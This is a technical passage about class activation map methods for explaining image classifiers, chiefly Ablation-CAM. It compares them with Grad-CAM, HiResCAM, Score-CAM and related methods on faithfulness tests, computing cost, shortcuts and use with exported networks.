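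In the two-cell example, this gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the top cell and 0 × 5 = 0 for the bottom one. If the head ignores a cell, the derivative there is zero in every map, so the cell stays dark no matter how active it is. HiResCAM's perfect score in the unseen-region study therefore follows from its formula.

How much more it guarantees depends on the head. Draelos and Carin distinguish three cases:

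| Layers after the last feature maps | What HiResCAM shows |
|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer | The same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM |
| One fully connected layer, without pooling | Exactly how much each cell adds to the class score |
| Several fully connected layers | No guarantee that it highlights only relevant cells |

VGG-16 belongs in the last row. HiResCAM also relies on gradients, so saturation in VGG-16's head can make it miss evidence that ablation would detect.

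Taimeskhanov and colleagues report another drawback. On their masked network, HiResCAM leaves 61% of the image dark, although only 24% is unseen. The dark area is close to the 64% of each map that the nine ignored rows occupy, and it is slightly smaller because smooth enlargement spreads some brightness across the boundary. Pixels in the middle of the image can influence the class score through cells in the top five rows, but HiResCAM places that influence at the top. It correctly shows which cells the head used, but a viewer will read the heatmap as showing which pixels influenced the score. Ablation-CAM has this problem too, in addition to its error about which cells the head used.

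Draelos and Carin also asked people to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps. They used PASCAL VOC photographs and a ResNet-34 modified to end in one fully connected layer without pooling, for which HiResCAM gives the exact breakdown of the score. For each of 250 image-class pairs, five online workers compared the two heatmaps. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 53% of answers called Grad-CAM more focused and 26% chose HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines, with an average IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM.

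So people tended to find the less accurate heatmap more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin did not include Ablation-CAM, but it spreads a feature map's weight over the whole map in the same way. This is another reason not to treat the 2020 viewer preferences as evidence of faithfulness.

### Scrambling the trained weights

Another test, *parameter randomization*, replaces an ordinary trained network's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the heatmap changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it on the reasoning that the weights contain everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same without them cannot help debug the network. The test can randomize all the layers at once or cumulatively, one after another, or it can randomize a single layer and leave the rest intact.

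No one appears to have published results of this test for Ablation-CAM. Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM passes, as do Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues give more detailed figures. They randomized the weights of an EfficientNet-B1 trained on brain scans, starting from the classifier head. For 60 scans, they measured the absolute rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomization, averaged over five random draws. A lower correlation means that the heatmap depends more on the learned weights.

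| Method | Only the head randomized | Randomized down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.304 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.364 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.387 |

Eigen-CAM computes its heatmap from the feature maps alone, so changing the head does not affect the heatmap. LayerCAM almost fails as well, although it passed DiFull. The small differences in the right-hand column mean little, because results varied considerably between random draws.

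Ablation-CAM would probably pass, since a new head changes every score drop. But it divides each drop by the class score, which could make it look less sensitive than it is. If the head is global average pooling and a linear layer with no constant term, the drops add up to the class score, so the Ablation-CAM weights add up to 1 for any head, trained or random. If a random head gives a negative score, the division reverses the signs of the drops, and the heatmap tends to brighten wherever the maps are active. The trained heatmap is likely to be bright in some of the same places. Anyone running the test should therefore also try the raw score drops.

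The result also depends on the similarity measure. Two heatmaps with values of (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) rank their cells in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.98. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents a vision transformer with built-in explanations, the model's own heatmaps kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals after full randomization, but the overlap between their brightest tenths fell to 0.109, about what chance would give. RISE also had a cosine similarity close to 1. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that coarse heatmaps such as Grad-CAM's also look more alike before and after randomization because of their structure. Ablation-CAM's heatmaps are just as coarse.

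Passing a randomization test doesn't establish that a heatmap is faithful. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), Grad-CAM's heatmaps were among those that changed most when the convolutional and linear layers of image classifiers were randomized, but the paper warns against reading this as faithfulness. The unseen-region study shows why, because Grad-CAM still highlights an animal that the network cannot use, even though the method's weights depend on what the network has learned.

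### The boxer that the network no longer recognized

In the adversarial example described earlier, VGG-16's confidence in "boxer" fell from 42% to 0.02%, but the Ablation-CAM heatmap still marked the dog. Desai and Ramaswamy call this robustness, but it can also be evidence against the method. If a heatmap is supposed to explain the network's confidence in "boxer", it should change when that confidence falls so sharply. An unchanged heatmap is a failure in parameter randomization tests for a similar reason.

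Which reading is right depends on what happened to the class scores, and the supplement gives only the confidences. From the softmax formula,

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = y_c - \ln\sum_{j \neq c} e^{y_j}$$

The left side fell from −0.3 to −8.5, so the boxer score lost 8.2 points relative to the combined score of the other classes. If the boxer score started at 15 and the alteration only raised the other classes' scores, the boxer score is still 15 and the evidence for a boxer is intact. The heatmap should then stay the same, since it explains the class score and not the confidence.

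If the rival classes' scores did not change, the boxer score fell from 15 to 6.8, a loss of more than half. The heatmap could still look identical, because Ablation-CAM's weights are fractions of the class score. A feature map whose removal used to lower the score by 3 points out of 15 had a weight of 0.2, and the weight is still 0.2 if its removal now lowers the score by 1.36 points out of 6.8. Ablation-CAM shows how the remaining evidence is distributed, so it does not reveal a proportional loss of evidence.

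*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that explanations should stay nearly the same under small, non-adversarial changes to the input. For changes to the model, it requires stability only when the model's predictive behaviour changes little. The altered photograph meets neither condition, so the proposal does not require its explanation to stay the same.

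To test whether the heatmap reflects evidence for a boxer specifically, one could compute a second heatmap for a class that was never in the picture, such as "tabby cat". If the second heatmap also marked the dog, the method would be finding the most prominent object. To explain why the network rejected "boxer", one could ablate the feature maps and measure how much the difference between the two scores changes, taking the boxer score minus the score of the class that replaced it.

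## Computing time and ways to reduce it

Ablation-CAM has a reputation for being slow. It needs one forward pass per feature map, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues call the computation for Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM "prohibitive for wide layers" and limited their main comparison to methods about as fast as Grad-CAM, so Ablation-CAM's slowness also limits how much evidence there is about it.

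The number of passes is a poor measure of the computation needed, because most of each pass repeats what the first one already computed. Depending on the implementation, calculating the same weights for VGG-16 can take 512 full passes or the equivalent of about half of one. For ResNet-50, it can take almost no computation.

### Counting the operations

Nearly all the computation in a convolutional network is multiply-adds, each a multiplication followed by an addition. VGG-16 performs about 15.5 billion for a 224 by 224 pixel image. The thirteen convolutional layers account for 15.35 billion and the three fully connected layers in the head for 0.124 billion. These counts and the ones that follow are calculated from the layer sizes.

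The simplest program runs the whole network on the image 512 times, zeroing a different map each time. The layers before the ablation produce the same feature maps on every run, so a program can store those maps and rerun only the head. This takes 512 × 0.124 billion, or about 63 billion, multiply-adds, which is about as many as four full passes.

Most of that remaining work is in the first fully connected layer, and a program can avoid nearly all of it. Write $a^k$ for the 49 numbers that map $k$ passes on after pooling, $W_k$ for the layer's learned weights for those numbers, and $b$ for its constant terms. Before its ReLU, the layer computes

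$$h = b + \sum_k W_k a^k$$

Zeroing map $k$ removes one term from the sum, so the new value is $h - W_k a^k$. Computing this term for all 512 maps takes as many multiply-adds as running the layer once. A ReLU comes next, so the program must run the second fully connected layer for every ablation, at 16.8 million multiply-adds each. In the third layer it needs only the output for the chosen class. The total is 8.7 billion multiply-adds, or 0.56 of a full pass. Calculating all 1,000 class scores for each ablation would raise the total to 0.70 of a pass.

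| Work after the first forward pass, VGG-16 | Multiply-adds | Equivalent full passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole network for each map | 7,921 billion | 512 |
| Rerun only the head | 63 billion | 4.1 |
| Subtract each map's share from the first fully connected layer | 8.7 billion | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM's backward pass through the head | 0.12 billion | 0.008 |

The first three rows give the same Ablation-CAM weights, apart from rounding. A program can also skip any map that is zero everywhere, because removing it cannot change the score.

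Grad-CAM's computing time also depends on the implementation. The method needs derivatives only as far back as the chosen feature maps, but a backward pass written for training continues to the first layer and also computes a derivative for every learned weight. This adds roughly as much work as two forward passes. An efficient implementation of Ablation-CAM can therefore need fewer operations than an inefficient one of Grad-CAM.

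If the network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, Ablation-CAM does not need to rerun the network. The score drop for each map is its learned weight for the class times its mean activation, which the first forward pass already computes. For ResNet-50, 2,048 multiplications give the same score drops as rerunning the network 2,048 times, at about 4.1 billion multiply-adds per run.

### Why the cost returns in earlier layers

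An earlier layer gives a finer heatmap, but more of the network then comes after the ablation. These are the costs for VGG-16 if the program stores the feature maps and reruns everything after them:

| Source of the feature maps | Number of maps | Equivalent full passes |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 512 | 4.1 |
| One convolutional layer earlier | 512 | 19 |
| Last layer before the fourth pooling step | 512 | 50 |
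| Last layer before the third pooling step | 256 | 102 |

Subtraction helps here too, because a convolution also sums contributions from its input maps. In the second-to-last layer, it reduces the computation from 19 passes to about four. But it works only up to the next ReLU, so it saves less computation when more layers follow.

The change is more abrupt in ResNet-50. Ablating the last stage's maps requires no extra passes. One stage earlier, there are 1,024 maps, and a whole stage of convolutions and ReLUs separates them from the class score. Rerunning that stage for every map takes about as much computation as 200 full passes.

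Score-CAM, as Wang and colleagues designed it, cannot use any of these shortcuts. Each mask changes the pixels of the image, which changes the activations in every layer. No activations stored from the original run can be reused, so Score-CAM needs 512 full passes for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. A linear head doesn't help, because the layers before it are not linear.

Pham (2023) writes in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* that the speed of both Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM depends on the number of channels, the input resolution and the capacity of the network. This is right for Score-CAM, but Ablation-CAM with stored maps reruns only the layers after the ablation for each channel, so a deeper or wider first part of the network adds to the computing time only once.

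### What the library stores, and memory

The pytorch-grad-cam library stores only the output of the layer the user names. During the ablations, it passes 32 copies of the same image through the earlier layers, discards the result and substitutes the stored maps. If the user names only the last ReLU of VGG-16's convolutional part, all thirteen convolutional layers run again for every ablation.

Naming the whole convolutional part as one block avoids this, because the library then replaces the entire block and runs only the fully connected layers. In the usual PyTorch version of VGG-16, the block includes the final pooling step, so the heatmap has 7 by 7 cells instead of 14 by 14. The weights don't change, because pooling treats each map separately and a map of zeros stays zero. Changing this one line of the user's code can reduce the number of passes from about 512 to about four.

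Running several ablations together in a batch makes better use of a graphics processor, because the program reads the weights once per batch instead of once per ablation. VGG-16's head has 124 million learned weights, or 494 megabytes at four bytes each. A program that runs 512 ablations one at a time reads them 512 times, or 253 gigabytes in total. In batches of 32, the library's default, it reads them 16 times, or 7.9 gigabytes. For a single image, reading the weights can take longer than the arithmetic, so operation counts alone would underestimate the time.

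The memory needed for a batch depends mostly on where in the network the runs start. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces 3.2 million activations per image, so a batch of 32 needs 411 megabytes for that layer's output alone. The pooled maps are much smaller, so all 512 ablated copies take up 51 megabytes, and the program can run them through the head in one batch. With subtraction, it stores only 4,096 numbers per ablation, or 8 megabytes in total.

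### Testing only some of the maps

If these exact shortcuts are not enough, a program can ablate fewer maps, which cuts the number of runs roughly in proportion. The library has an experimental option that does this, off by default. It finds the main pattern of variation in the feature maps, as Eigen-CAM does, and marks the cells where that pattern is strong. It then ranks the maps by how much of their activation falls inside the marked area, ablates only the top share, and gives the rest a weight of zero.

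This selection does not depend on the class. Suppose a photograph shows a large dog and a small cat, and the user wants the heatmap for "cat". If the marked area covers only the dog, the option may skip the maps that respond to the cat. It may also skip maps with negative weights that would have darkened other parts of the heatmap.

Gradients can make the selection specific to the class. Eshghi and colleagues describe gScoreCAM, a version of Score-CAM for the image-and-text model CLIP. It uses gradients to choose the channels, then weights them using forward passes. It runs about eight times as fast as Score-CAM on CLIP and still locates objects well. The same idea would work for ablation, but a saturated map with a gradient of zero might never be selected, even though Ablation-CAM was designed to handle such maps.

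### Grouping similar maps

In *Ablation-CAM++*, Salama, Adly and Torki (2022) ablate groups of feature maps instead of single ones. They cluster the maps, repeatedly split each cluster in two to form a binary tree, measure the effect of removing each subgroup, and prune the tree to avoid unnecessary splits. They report that this takes less than half the time of Ablation-CAM.

The tree saves time only through pruning. A full binary tree with 512 single maps at its ends has 1,023 groups, so testing them all would take about twice as many runs as testing every map. Pruning is safe if the maps in a group have similar effects on the score. But if removing one map lowers the score by 3 points and removing another raises it by 3, removing both may leave the score unchanged. A rule that stops at groups with a small joint drop would then miss two important maps. Eshghi and colleagues also note that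 grouping can smooth out fine detail.

Removing maps in groups can also reveal evidence that single ablations miss, because removing two redundant maps together lowers the class score even though removing either one alone may not. Grouping can therefore be more informative than the exact method when a group contains such maps, even though it is an approximation.

*Cluster-CAM* goes much further from the original method. It uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the maps into a few clusters, and averages the maps within each. It then masks the image with each averaged map and runs the whole network, as Score-CAM would. The heatmap combines only the clusters with the highest and the lowest score:

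$$H = \beta F_{\text{highest}} - (1-\beta) F_{\text{lowest}}$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. With six clusters, this takes six passes. On ImageNet, Cluster-CAM had an average drop of 11.60%, compared with 12.38% for Ablation-CAM and 17.94% for Grad-CAM.

Cluster-CAM's small lead doesn't make it a good approximation of Ablation-CAM. It measures no score drops and uses the scores only to choose two clusters, so the other four have no effect on the heatmap. The lowest-scoring cluster may also support the class. If the six masked images score 12, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, the last one still contains evidence for the class, but Cluster-CAM subtracts its cluster. In a photograph of a guenon, an African monkey, it subtracted the face and highlighted only the forehead. *Cluster-CAM* presents this as insight into how the network tells guenons from langurs, but the subtraction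 rule could produce the same heatmap even if the face supported the class.

The heatmaps also change with the number of clusters. For AlexNet, an intermediate number between two and eight usually worked best, although two was best for a picture of beer. There is no obvious way to choose the number for a new image.

*Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) divides the maps into 32 groups of neighbouring channels instead of clustering them. It weights the maps with Grad-CAM's gradients, adds them up within each group, and discards values below the group's 70th percentile. Each result becomes a mask that keeps part of the image and blurs the rest. The group's weight is the network's confidence in the masked image minus its confidence in the fully blurred image.

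The order of channels in a trained network is arbitrary, so neighbouring maps need have nothing in common. Even so, a few groups were enough for most of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area on 5,000 ImageNet images, and higher values are better:

| Number of groups | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.51 |
| 4 | 53.07 |
| 8 | 53.65 |
| 32 | 54.17 |
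| 256 | 54.56 |

Going from 32 to 256 groups takes eight times as many runs and adds only 0.39 points. Group-CAM already uses gradients to weight the maps within each group, so 32 ablations may not be enough for Ablation-CAM. The test may also favour Group-CAM, since the test and the method both replace pixels with blurred ones. Unlike Ablation-CAM, Group-CAM depends on gradients, so if a group's gradients are all zero, its mask is empty.

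### Masking positions instead of channels

ReciproCAM runs the rest of the network once for each position in the feature maps instead of once for each channel. As Pham describes it, each run keeps the activations of all channels at one position and sets every other position to zero. The resulting class score becomes that position's value in the heatmap. A layer of 7 by 7 positions needs 49 runs and one of 14 by 14 needs 196, regardless of the number of channels.

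Eshghi and colleagues cite ReciproCAM as running 148 times as fast as Score-CAM. Part of the difference comes from the number of runs, since ReciproCAM needs one for each of the 49 positions in ResNet-50's last stage, while Score-CAM needs one for each of the 2,048 maps. The rest is probably due to running only the layers after the feature maps. Pham reproduces figures from the ReciproCAM paper that give the method an ADCC score of 81.38, compared with 78.55 for Score-CAM and 76.4 for Grad-CAM. Pham also lists ReciproCAM as "not reproducible", so these results need independent confirmation.

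Testing positions directly avoids the problem of a single weight brightening a whole map, because keeping only a position the head ignores gives the same score as keeping nothing. But the method tests whether each position is sufficient by itself, so it can miss positions the prediction depends on. If the head needs a wheel in one place and a windscreen in another, keeping either position alone may not raise the score, and both would look unimportant. Unlike Ablation-CAM's weights, the method also does not show which learned pattern mattered.

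For a head with global average pooling and a linear layer, the result follows without any runs. With only cell $(i,j)$ left, and $b_c$ as the constant term for class $c$, the score is

$$b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k u_k A^k_{ij}$$

This is the original CAM value for the cell, divided by the number of cells, plus a constant. ReciproCAM therefore adds information beyond CAM only when the head is nonlinear or the maps come from an earlier layer.

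### Replacing the ablations with one backward pass

The fastest approximation uses gradients, which Ablation-CAM was designed to avoid. Multiplying each activation in a map by its gradient and summing the products approximates the map's score drop, so one backward pass gives estimates for all 512 maps. Fu and colleagues measured the accuracy of this approximation for the last spatial layer of VGG-16. Over the ImageNet validation images, the errors added up to 8.5% of the combined size of the true drops. The largest relative errors were usually in maps that hardly affected the score.

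An average error of 8.5% is small enough for many uses, but the estimate can still be badly wrong on individual images where the head is saturated. To help detect such cases, one could run the head without each of the ten most active maps, compare the measured drops with the estimates, and carry out all 512 ablations only if the two disagree. Eshghi and colleagues suggest that the field similarly use fast gradients by default and perturbation where the gradients seem unreliable.

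LIFT-CAM also needs only one backward pass, and on VGG-16 its weights came slightly closer to the Shapley values than Ablation-CAM's did. Jung and Oh implement it by overriding the software's gradient rules. However, it does not directly measure the effect of removing each map, and it is least accurate in the earlier layers, where replacing ablation would save the most time.

### Measured times

The table lists computing times from four papers, in seconds per image. Hardware and software differ between rows, so only times within a row are comparable.

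| Set-up | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Score-CAM | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues: VGG-16, Titan Xp | 0.021 | 0.735 | not timed | XGrad-CAM, 0.021 |
| *Cluster-CAM*: RTX 3070 | 0.078 | 2.206 | 4.647 | Cluster-CAM, 0.382 |
| Zhang and colleagues: ResNet-50, RTX 2080 Ti | 0.03 | not timed | 2.46 | Group-CAM, 0.09 |
| Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues: EfficientNet-B1, T4 | 0.916 | not timed | 7.496 | Eigen-CAM, 4.025 |

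None of the four timing reports gives a batch size, and *Cluster-CAM* gives no unit, although seconds is the likely one.

In the first row, Ablation-CAM takes 35 times as long as Grad-CAM. One image still takes less than a second, but the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about ten hours instead of 18 minutes, which helps explain why researchers leave the method out of large comparisons.

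Each ablation in that row took 1.4 milliseconds. A Titan Xp reads at most about 548 gigabytes per second from its memory, so reading the weights of VGG-16's head 512 times would take at least 0.46 seconds. The measured 0.735 seconds is therefore consistent with rerunning only the head, one ablation at a time. If Fu and colleagues did that, batching alone would have made Ablation-CAM several times faster.

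In the second row, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM both made 256 forward passes, the number of maps in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but Ablation-CAM took a little under half as long as Score-CAM. AlexNet's head accounts for only about a twelfth of the network's multiply-adds, so the Ablation-CAM program probably reran more than the head, or fixed delays took up much of the time. Cluster-CAM's six passes would take about 0.11 seconds at Score-CAM's speed, so clustering presumably took most of its 0.382 seconds.

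The last row shows the most recent measurements. Score-CAM took 8.18 times as long as Grad-CAM, a surprisingly small ratio for a method that runs the network once per channel. If the layer had 320 channels, each Score-CAM pass took at most 23 milliseconds, so a forward pass can explain only a small part of Grad-CAM's 916 milliseconds. Fixed delays in the program probably make up much of the rest, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much computation the methods themselves need. The program also affected the result for Eigen-CAM, which needs only one forward pass but took 4.4 times as long as Grad-CAM because the program decomposed a large matrix inefficiently.

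### Networks that provide no gradients

Developers often export a trained network to a format such as ONNX, or run it with a toolkit such as OpenVINO. Pham notes that the faster, gradient-based methods may not work in these settings. The exported version typically supports only forward passes. Anyone who still has the original network can compute gradients on it, but the exported version may behave differently, especially if it stores numbers with less precision.

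Ablation-CAM can explain the exported network itself, provided that the software can read and overwrite the feature maps. One way to allow this is to export the network in two parts. The first part outputs the feature maps, and the second, the head, takes them as input and returns the class scores. This split also ensures that only the head runs again for each removed map. Score-CAM has to read the feature maps but not overwrite them, and ReciproCAM works with the same two parts as Ablation-CAM.

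Low precision can hide the drop in score when a map is removed. When 512 maps share a class score of 20, each contributes about 0.04 points on average. If the exported network rounds its outputs to steps of 0.1, removing one such map may leave the reported score unchanged. Rounding of that size could reduce most of the weights to zero.
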